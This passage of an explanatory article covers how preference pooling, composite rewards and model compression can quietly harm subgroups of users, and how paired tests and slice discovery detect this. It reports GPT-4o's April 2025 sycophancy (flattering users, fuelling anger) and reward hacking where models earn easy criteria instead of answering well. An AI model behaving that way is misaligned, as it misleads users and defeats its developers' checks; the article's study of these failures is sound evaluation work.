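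For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training the chatbot itself.

### Two groups with different curves

These experiments track one gold score for everybody. If people differ, their curves may peak at different distances. The following illustration uses invented numbers and the best-of-n formula. Group A makes up 90% of users and group B makes up 10%. The true gain for each is

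- group A: d(1 − 0.2d)
- group B: d(1 − 0.5d)

The average over all users is 0.9 × d(1 − 0.2d) + 0.1 × d(1 − 0.5d) = d − 0.23d², which peaks at d = 1/0.46, or about 2.17.

| Distance d | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (best for B) | +0.80 | +0.50 | +0.77 |
| 1.50 | +1.05 | +0.38 | +0.98 |
| 2.00 | +1.20 | 0.00 | +1.08 |
| 2.17 (best average) | +1.23 | −0.19 | +1.09 |
| 2.50 (best for A) | +1.25 | −0.63 | +1.06 |

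When the true average peaks, group B is worse off than before training began. The developers in this example haven't over-optimised by their own standard, because they measured that average and stopped training exactly at its peak, which no real developer could do.

The average is almost flat near its peak, so stopping at d = 2 removes group B's loss and lowers the average by less than 0.01. In best-of-n sampling, that means choosing from about 150 answers instead of about 300. Stopping at d = 1.5 gives up a tenth of the average gain and leaves B clearly better off than at the start. If B made up more than a sixth of users, the average would peak before d = 2, and B would gain from training.

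A group's curve may turn down early because the reward model has seen few of its comparisons. But the limit proved by Aouad and colleagues suggests that scarcity alone does only modest harm. If every comparison is relevant to every question, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 lowers the limit by only about 9%. A small group is at greater risk if it wants something different from everyone else, because the other comparisons then train the reward model to score the group's preferred answers lower.

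### What pooling does to disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

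Suppose that 80% of users are high-income students and the rest are low-income. A reward model trained on their choices will score an answer that mentions the grant 1.39 points (log(0.8/0.2)) below one that leaves it out. Suppose also that mentioning the grant makes the answer worth 1 unit less to each high-income student and 20 units more to each low-income student. The average effect is −0.8 + 4 = +3.2, so the chatbot should mention it. If the benefit to each low-income student were only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave it out. The recorded choices are identical in both cases, because users record only which answer they prefer, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

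They also prove that, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen answers, standard training instead ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer.

Unlike majority rule, pooling can favour a compromise that suits the minority. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons. Y wins 40% of the time against X and always beats Z, so it wins 70% on average and gets the highest score, although most people prefer X. But pooling tends to hurt a minority whose members care far more than everyone else about the matter in dispute.

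Ignoring strength of feeling also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the ranking matches average value when hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, as ordinary carelessness might.

In a small test of the theory, each option had a stated value between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their stated value, while the rest were worth either double that or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count. Under that rule, an option worth 0.9 on average ranks level with one worth 0.4, because half the time the 0.9 option is worth nothing and loses to almost every other option.

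They then examined a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had judged half of the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A model trained on the mixture has no information about which standard applied. The researchers estimated that the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in value in the helpfulness data, 77% in the harmlessness data and 53% in the two combined, with hidden context accounting for the rest. The combined reward model also scored unsafe answers above safe ones more often than the model trained only on harmlessness. The conflict here is between two instructions to the judges, not two groups of users, but pooling the data hides both kinds of conflict in the same way.

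### A reward model trained mostly on one group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a chatbot trained on a single reward pooled across groups of users must serve a group less well than a chatbot trained for that group alone. The minimum shortfall is proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the people giving feedback. If a group shrinks from half of those people to a tenth, 1 − η rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

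In the first experiment, 80% of the feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. GPT-2, an early language model, learned to write very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A review can be both positive and short, and the model learned to write such reviews when the researchers trained it for whichever group was currently doing worse.

Their second experiment used GPT-4 to simulate users with different tastes. The researchers varied the ratio of majority to minority users in the training data and measured how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column below is the average for the two groups, weighted by their share of users, which the paper doesn't report.

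| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Groups count equally | Groups count by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss, so optimising the chatbot against it should tend to move the chatbot away from what they want. Yet a developer who tested the reward model on a typical mix of users would see 68.9% accuracy, slightly higher than when the two groups were the same size and the model worked well for both.

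For each of three pairs of groups, the researchers then trained Tulu 2, a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, on these rewards and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original. At 10:1, the majority preferred the trained chatbot in 54% to 56% of comparisons, and the minority preferred it in 45% to 46%. By that measure, the minority would have been better off without the training, like group B in the illustration. But the test used only 50 questions, so chance alone would typically move each figure by about 7 points. The reward model's accuracy is stronger evidence, though the users in both tests were simulated.

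*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also found that averaging leaves minority groups less well served, but again in a controlled setting, and it calls for tests on the data companies use. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared existing reward models' scores with people's opinions on controversial topics and found poor agreement with several demographic groups. That doesn't establish that pooling preferences caused the mismatch, or that chatbots trained on these rewards got worse for those groups. Researchers have proposed ways to keep different preferences separate, but according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied them to widely available models.

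### Rewards with several parts

Developers often combine several rewards, such as rewards for helpfulness, safety and style. They then have to choose a weight for each, but the right weight for one reward depends on the others.

Suppose that one reward encourages detail and another encourages politeness, and that both make answers longer. Let x and y be the amounts of each, and let the true value of an answer be

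V = 2x + 2y − x² − y² − xy

The last term stands for the reader's impatience when an answer is both detailed and elaborately polite. Extra detail helps until x = 1 when there is no added politeness, but only until x = 0.5 when politeness is at 1. A developer who tested each reward separately would set both at 1, for a total value of 1, which is no better than using either reward alone. The best combination sets both at two thirds, for a value of 1.33.

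Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in a real model in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. When they trained on either reward alone, an independent quality score rose and then fell.

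They then fitted a surface to predict the quality score from both rewards together. Its highest point was at different reward levels from the peaks found for each reward separately. To check that this difference mattered, they trained models to reach chosen levels of the two rewards and go no further. The levels taken from the joint surface gave better results than those found one reward at a time, and better results than levels 10% higher or lower.

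The quality score averaged six automatic measures of wording and variety. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it because it showed Goodhart's law for both rewards, not because it matched human judgement. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often rewards turn harmful, but it does support the claim that testing each reward alone can misjudge the point at which it does. The best fixed weights also depend on how long training lasts, because a weight that works well in a short run can push one reward too far in a longer one.

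A fixed weight also doesn't reflect how hard each reward is to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical chatbot scored on a list of criteria. Correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same credit as reminding them to drink water, which takes almost no skill. To test the incentive without training a model, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward substantially, while rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by only about a point.

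Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same tendency more generally: fixed weights steer training towards the rewards that are easiest to earn or come most often. Each reward may be reasonable by itself, so *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the fault as a property of the combination. The fault exists when the answers that maximise the combined reward are truly worse than some alternative with a lower combined reward.

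### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem occurred in 2025. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

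OpenAI trains its models with a combination of rewards for things like being correct, helpful and safe, and for being liked by users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably encouraged sycophancy too. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

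The company's standard tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and training had just optimised that same signal, so the trial was a poor check on whether optimising it had made the model's behaviour worse.

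Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody specifically reported sycophancy. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, the model was clearly misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

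Only the testers' impressions picked up this loss, and they had no fixed weight in the decision. The tests themselves missed it, as tests also missed the loss caused by Claude Code's word limit a year later. OpenAI has not published the weights on its rewards or an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. People who came to ChatGPT in distress may well have been at greater risk from a model that reinforced negative emotions, but the account gives no results by type of user. The episode is therefore evidence that a reweighted composite reward misfired, but not that one group of users lost while others gained.

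## Measuring the damage when the groups are known

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting performance separately for each group instead of as one average. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gave no results by type of user.

The method needs each test item to be labelled with its region. Breaking down results by group is routine in medicine. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results by race, gender and age. A breakdown of one version's results shows where it does badly, but not whether a recent change caused the problem. Testers can check this by running the old and new versions on the same items.

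### Counting items lost and gained

Most items are right under both versions or wrong under both, so they don't affect the change in accuracy, and the rest are flips. If the new version gets *b* items wrong that the old one got right, and *c* items right that the old one got wrong, accuracy on a test of N items falls by (b − c)/N.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use these two counts to test whether a fall is more than chance. If the versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would give at least b heads:

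p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ, where n = b + c

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is a one-sided version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It checks only for losses, which makes it more sensitive to them.

Suppose that on a test of 5,000 items, a new version loses 130 and gains 120, and that one region of 250 items accounts for 22 of the losses and 6 of the gains.

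| | Items | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 5,000 | 130 | 120 | −0.2 points | 0.28 |
| One region | 250 | 22 | 6 | −6.4 points | 0.002 |
| Everything else | 4,750 | 108 | 114 | +0.1 points | 0.68 |

A fair coin would produce a result like the whole test's more than a quarter of the time, so a developer who checked only the total would have no reason to worry. A fair coin would produce a result like the region's about once in 540 tries.

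Using the same items for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. If accuracy in the region fell from 80% to 73.6%, treating the two results as separate samples would give a standard error of 3.8 points for the difference and a p-value of about 0.045. With the paired counts, the standard error is 2.1 points.

### What the test found in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues tested the method on several open language models, using up to 25,282 items from six benchmarks. They first made changes to Llama 3.1 8B that should not affect its answers, such as rerunning it or switching the hardware or software. These changes flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items, but losses and gains were close to balanced, and the test flagged none of the changes.

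It did flag all three models that had been cut to four bits. It also flagged a milder change to the key–value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for the text so far. When the cache was stored in an 8-bit format called FP8, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 1,241 items and gained 1,042, a fall of 0.79 points (p ≈ 0.00002).

After the same change, a 70-billion-parameter model lost 453 items and gained 395, a fall of 0.3 points. Kübler and colleagues say the method can confidently attribute falls of this size to real damage, but the p-value here was 0.025, which is much weaker evidence. They also flag a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, so the chance of a false alarm can exceed 5%.

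The three tests combine the benchmarks differently. The pooled test adds up all the losses and gains, so each benchmark counts in proportion to its size. The "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a fall and calculates how often chance would produce evidence that strong in at least one benchmark. Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' p-values. In simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting damage spread across every benchmark, and the max drop test was best when only one was affected.

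One 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 577 items and gained 549, for a pooled p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that supplied under 5% of the items, it lost 17 and gained 4. The max drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. Since the study tested 13 compressed versions, one such result could still be chance, and repeating the test on new science questions would help settle it.

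### Testing many regions

A developer who tests 20 regions at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed, assuming the regions' results are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 20 regions the threshold is 0.0025, so the result for the region in the example, which has an exact p-value of 0.0019, is still significant.

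*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolkit for checking medical AI, uses a slightly more sensitive version called Holm–Bonferroni. This method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The toolkit also lets users exclude very small groups.

No correction for multiple comparisons works if the developer looks through the results and then tests only the worst-looking group, because the number of comparisons is no longer known. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which search for possible problems, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance. If a search turns up a suspicious region, the developer can form a hypothesis about it and test that on fresh items.

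### How many items a region needs

The number of items needed to detect a fall depends on the share of items that flip, *f*, as well as the size of the fall, δ. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the formula in Kübler and colleagues' paper gives approximately

N = 6.2 × f / δ²

More flips make a given fall harder to detect, because they add noise. If 10% of items flip, the region needs this many:

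| True fall in the region | Testing one region | Testing 20, with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 530 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,480 |
| 1 point | 6,180 | 13,310 |

If a region makes up 1% of a randomly drawn test, the test needs 69,000 items to include 690 from that region. Collecting items for the region directly usually takes less effort.

With 100 items, the smallest fall that the test can reliably detect is about 8 points. If ten items flip, eight losses and two gains produce a fall of 6 points, with a p-value of 0.055. Nine losses and one gain produce a fall of 8 points, with a p-value of 0.011.

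Many real tests have fewer items than this. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in 12 languages, has about 26 items per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of the items in a language, their scores must differ by 34 points to separate them reliably at the stricter 1% level. The largest possible gap is 25 points, which occurs when one system wins every disagreement, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

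Comparing two groups of people takes even more data than comparing two versions on the same items, because the results can't be paired. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risk, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. The median group in its data had 308 patients and the smallest had 30. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examines a content moderation system that wrongly blocked 2 of 12 harmless items whose language it couldn't identify and 4 of 46 harmless items in English. The 8-point gap was not statistically significant. With so few items, the true gap would have to be about 36 to 41 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

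Developers can get more from a fixed testing budget by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers. It was either right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. Removing these nearly halved the benchmark but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by the 8-bit cache. The shorter test exaggerates any fall in accuracy because it omits questions whose results would have stayed the same. It would also miss damage to questions the original model always got right.

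### When the test finds nothing

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a region is unharmed. If accuracy truly falls by 5 points in a region with 100 items, and 10% of items flip, the test will miss the fall more than half the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns that "no significant difference" on 200 items can establish very little.

Reporting the range of changes that fit the data is more informative. Suppose the region loses five items and gains five. The measured change is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 6. To claim that a change is safe, a developer should choose the largest acceptable fall in advance and show that the interval excludes any larger fall. Suppose the limit is 3 points, 10% of items flip and the change is truly harmless. The developer then needs about 870 items for an 80% chance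 of showing that it is safe, compared with 690 for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall.

### The dispute over flips

The paired test ignores flips that cancel out. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue that these flips matter too. They compressed several language models in six ways and found that accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. A compressed model is meant to replace the original without users noticing, so they recommend measuring how much its behaviour has changed as well as its accuracy.

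Losses and gains tend to balance because compression mainly changes close calls, and a model's wrong answers are more often close calls than its right ones. In one four-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. On a four-choice question, a changed wrong answer also has at least a fair chance of being right.

Dutta and colleagues then had GPT-4 grade written answers to 80 two-part questions. Models with more flips wrote worse answers. This supports their view that multiple-choice accuracy can miss a decline, but more severe compression could cause both the flips and the worse writing.

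Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur when nobody has changed the model. Processing a request alongside different ones can slightly alter the rounding and tip a close call. They also found that the number of flips was a poor guide to damage:

| Version | Items that flipped | Lost | Gained | Pooled p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, run again | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | 0.60 |
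| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 cache only | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit integers | 4.2% | 485 | 362 | 0.00001 |

The two FP8 versions have almost the same number of flips, but only one shows a loss of accuracy. The larger model has half as many flips but clearly got worse.

More recent experiments separate harmless noise from real changes in behaviour. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small Qwen model on 3,380 items. Sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.72% of the results. Seven time-saving features that should leave the answers unchanged, including speculative decoding, flipped between 1.47% and 1.78%, about the same as reordering. The FP8 cache flipped 3.36%, although accuracy hardly changed.

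Rane then repeated the experiment with software that makes each calculation independent of the other requests. This time, neither reordering nor any of the seven features changed the text. The FP8 cache still flipped 3.91% of the results, so lower precision caused these flips. Flips can therefore reveal a change that accuracy does not show, as Dutta and colleagues argue, but only when there are more of them than the system produces without that change.

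Whether such a change is harmful depends partly on who it affects. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) studied a 27-billion-parameter model that makes decisions such as sorting customer requests. On 31,275 questions, a four-bit version got 436 wrong that the original got right, and 430 right that the original got wrong. The four-bit version is about as accurate overall, but it is worse for someone whose request now goes to the wrong place.

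If the 436 losses are scattered at random, no region is worse off. If most of them belong to one region and the gains belong to others, the total hides the same kind of harm as in the 5,000-item example. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend reporting losses and gains separately, and doing so for each region would distinguish these two cases. They report a mild example from a smaller model, whose 8-bit version became 0.66 points worse at recognising requests that fitted none of the available categories, while its accuracy on ordinary requests held steady.

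### When groups bring different cases

A gap in accuracy between two groups can appear even when a system treats them the same. Suppose that a model predicts illness from a test result, and that the best possible prediction is right 90% of the time when the result is clear and 50% of the time when it is borderline. If 20% of the patients at clinic A and 60% of those at clinic B have borderline results, the best possible model is right for 82% of patients at A and 66% at B, even though it makes the same prediction for the same result at either clinic.

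Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that we should expect such gaps even from ideal models trained on plenty of representative data. They recommend adding a comparison that adjusts for the mix of cases. In the example, giving clinic A's borderline patients more weight, so that they make up 60% of the total, lowers the clinic's accuracy to 66% and closes the gap.

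Sutariya and Petersen ran into this problem with a model that detects cancer in photographs of skin lesions. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because cancer was more common in some groups than in others. They found no significant gaps between groups in the probability that the model ranks a cancerous lesion above a harmless one, a measure that doesn't depend on how common cancer is.

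In chest X-rays, they again found no significant difference between racial groups in how well the model ranked patients. But at a single cut-off, it wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. The ranking measure alone would therefore make the model look better than it would be in a hospital that used that cut-off.

Adjusting for the mix of cases can also hide a fault in the model. Suppose a better model could get 80% of borderline patients right. Replacing the poor model would raise accuracy by 6 points at clinic A and by 18 at clinic B, so keeping it does much more harm at clinic B. The adjusted comparison would still show no gap, because the poor model is equally bad with borderline results at both clinics. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a poor model from a difficult mix of cases.

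Testing the old and new versions on the same items avoids part of this difficulty. Each region's mix of cases stays the same, so it can't explain why a region got worse. The mix may still explain why one region declined more than another, for example because it contains more close calls.

### Losses where two groups overlap

Results for each group separately can miss a loss among people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose that a test has 250 items from each combination of age and sex, and that a new version changes the number of correct answers as follows:

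| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Older | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Older women and younger men have each lost 8 points of accuracy, but accuracy is unchanged for women, men, younger people and older people as whole groups. Barocas and colleagues cite *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial systems that predict a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall.

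*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) measured how often this kind of loss accompanies an apparent improvement. The study took predictions from American census data, such as whether someone has a job, and applied several methods for reducing gaps between groups. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or sex, either the gap between groups defined by both race and sex widened or accuracy fell in the worst-off of those groups.

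That figure needs a baseline, because small groups' results vary from run to run. Tomar compared runs of an ordinary model that differed only in random seed, which also changed the data sample, and found the same pattern in 55.0% of cases.

Nearly all of the excess came from a method that sets a different cut-off for each group to equalise their error rates. It made combined groups worse in 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap, but most of those models had lost too much accuracy for an auditor to accept. Among the 256 cases where accuracy was within one point of the ordinary model's, the rate was 61.7%, and the confidence interval included the baseline. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in both the whole population and the worst-off combined group, so it mostly made predictions worse for everyone.

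This method had a clearer effect on which combined group did worst. The worst group changed in 73.4% of the cases where the method made a combined group worse, compared with 58.4% when only the seed changed. A developer who kept checking only the previous worst group could therefore miss the current one. Checking every combination is harder. Five attributes with four values each give 20 single groups but 160 pairs, so each pair has fewer items and has to pass a stricter threshold.

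## Finding affected cases that nobody has labelled

Testing by group can only compare groups that somebody has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the categories developers have in their data. A hospital may record every patient's age and sex but not the detail in a scan that misleads the model.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

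*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets within a labelled category. Its main example is a model that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. AUC is the probability that the model ranks an X-ray with the condition above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a chest drain and 0.77 on cases without one.

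A chest drain is a tube that treats a collapsed lung, which can kill if untreated. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated carried most of the weight in the score. When the model reported a collapsed lung in an X-ray with a drain, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 60% when there was no drain.

The dataset had no label for drains. A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes, noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and labelled the test set for drains to measure the difference. This kind of audit depends on the reviewer seeing the pattern, and it can easily miss a subset that is rare but dangerous.

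Another approach is to list the important subsets in advance and label the test set accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures and found that it detected only 90% of the subtle ones. But such a list includes only the subsets someone thought of, and a new treatment can make it out of date.

The researchers also tried an automatic search, using k-means to cluster the X-rays by the model's internal representation of them. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed lungs in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few, a strong clue that the model did worse on collapsed lungs without drains. On X-rays of limbs, the same method hardly separated the subsets that the radiologist had found by hand.

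### Comparing many copies of two versions

Developers concerned about a particular change, such as compression, can start with the cases whose answers changed. Hooker and colleagues call these cases compression-identified exemplars. They trained 30 uncompressed networks to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs described earlier, and another 30 at each level of pruning. They listed a photograph if the most common answer among the uncompressed networks differed from the most common answer among the pruned ones. The method needs neither group labels nor correct answers.

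At 90% pruning, average accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 94.07%, but 3,229 photographs qualified for the list. Even the uncompressed networks classified only about half of them correctly. These figures are not quite consistent. In their earlier paper, Hooker and colleagues report that the list covers 16% of the test photographs. Getting half of those wrong would mean an error rate of at least 8%, but the networks' overall error rate was about 5%. The ImageNet figures are consistent and show the same pattern. The list covered 10% of the images, and an uncompressed network got 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images.

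The list mixes cases that got worse with cases that improved, and telling them apart requires the correct answers. The networks choose between only two answers, blond or not, so whenever the usual answers differ, one is right and the other wrong. Some entries are probably close calls, since 555 photographs qualified at 30% pruning, where accuracy did not fall.

Other entries on the list reflect faults in the test. When 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 ImageNet images, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the listed images and 9% of the others. The listed images were also more likely to show several objects, any of which could have been the right answer.

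Somebody still has to look through the list and work out what the affected cases have in common. Ranking the cases by the size of the disagreement helps. For example, a photograph classified as blond by 28 of 30 uncompressed networks but only 10 of 30 pruned ones deserves attention before one where the count fell from 16 to 14. Features that were rare in the training photographs were overrepresented on the list, but the researchers could check this only because the photographs came with labels for 40 features.

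The main obstacle is compute, because one comparison takes 60 training runs. That is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Running two existing language models many times takes much less compute, but it only averages out the randomness in each model's answers and does not show how differently another training run might have turned out.

### Clustering the errors

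Researchers often call a region a "slice", and searching for regions where a model does badly "slice discovery". Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method with three steps:

1. Convert each item into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar vectors. For everyday photographs they used CLIP, a model that does this for both pictures and text, so that a picture of a dog gets a vector close to that of the word "dog".
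2. Group items that have similar vectors, the same correct answer and the same answer from the model. One group might consist of empty skies in which the model wrongly sees birds.
3. Average the vectors in the group, subtract the average for its most common class, and pick the phrase whose vector best matches what is left.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a known weakness. Domino found 36% of the weak slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They warn that such a tool could give people a false sense of security. On everyday photographs, Domino's first choice of phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of weakness. When a model relied on a misleading clue, as with the chest drains, simply sorting the photographs by the correct answer and the model's answer worked better than Domino's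 second step.

The results also depend on which model produces the vectors. On everyday photographs, vectors from the model being examined gave results nearly 15 points worse than vectors from separately trained models. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that this is because a network learns during training to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as how a machine took the X-ray. If one of those differences causes errors, the affected images may not be close together, and clustering will then miss them.

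### Language models that propose and describe weaknesses

Newer methods use language models to suggest conditions that might cause errors. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, does this for models that locate objects in pictures. A language model proposes a condition, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a second model, which can process images, scores how well each object fits the description. The method keeps a proposal only if errors are more common among objects that fit it better.

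On a benchmark of weaknesses defined by three experts, 73% of the ten best-matching items per slice were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. These figures are probably too high for all the methods, because the researchers built the benchmark by replacing every prediction outside the chosen slices with the right answer. This removed the scattered errors that make real patterns hard to see.

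*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for weaknesses in language models by writing new questions. The system divides its budget between unexplored topics and small variations on questions the model has already got wrong. It uses web searches and short programs to check the correct answers. It then clusters the failures by question and kind of mistake, and another language model describes each cluster. The system also gives that model some of the nearest questions that the tested model got right, to keep the description from being too broad.

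The tested models failed between 38% and 86% of the questions derived from one general knowledge test. Those rates are little guide to ordinary use, because the system searched for failures. It also needs questions with checkable answers, so it can't test much of the advice people ask for.

These methods look for places where one model is weak, but the model may have been just as weak there before the latest change. *BehaviorBox* (2025) instead searches for fine-grained differences between two language models, which is closer to what a developer needs after compressing or retraining a model.

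A convincing description of a cluster of errors can still be wrong about their cause. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out that the model writing the description usually has no access to how the tested model reached its answers. Their method avoids this by using image classifiers that first identify named features, such as "dark skin", and then base the final answer on those features. Changing one feature at a time shows which features cause the errors. The method works only for classifiers built this way, and the researchers found that some of the resulting clusters were noise.

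The number of clusters is also an unreliable estimate of the number of faults. In *HiBug2* (2025), correcting a classifier's errors on white, sitting teddy bears also improved its accuracy on other slices that shared one of those features.

### Why a discovered pattern needs new cases

Testing many known groups risks false alarms, and searching for unlabelled groups increases that risk because it may involve trying far more patterns. Methods that use the errors to define the clusters make false patterns even more likely.

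In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 115 questions about long documents, and examined 34 properties of the questions, such as subject. They searched for patterns in about half of the questions and kept the rest for checking. In the first half, the error rate differed by at least 10 points between questions with and without a given property for 20 of the properties. Only one of those differences was clearly larger than what they got by shuffling the property labels at random. Questions with a high density of names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. In the second half, that difference was 5 points.

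Checking patterns on new cases removes many false ones, but with few cases it also removes real ones. In simulations with no real pattern, the check cut the chance of a false report from 23% to 8.5% for an audit of this size. In simulations with a real difference of 5 to 15 points, audits of 115 to 160 questions confirmed it less than 10% of the time. They confirmed it in about 80% of simulations only when the difference reached 36 to 47 points.

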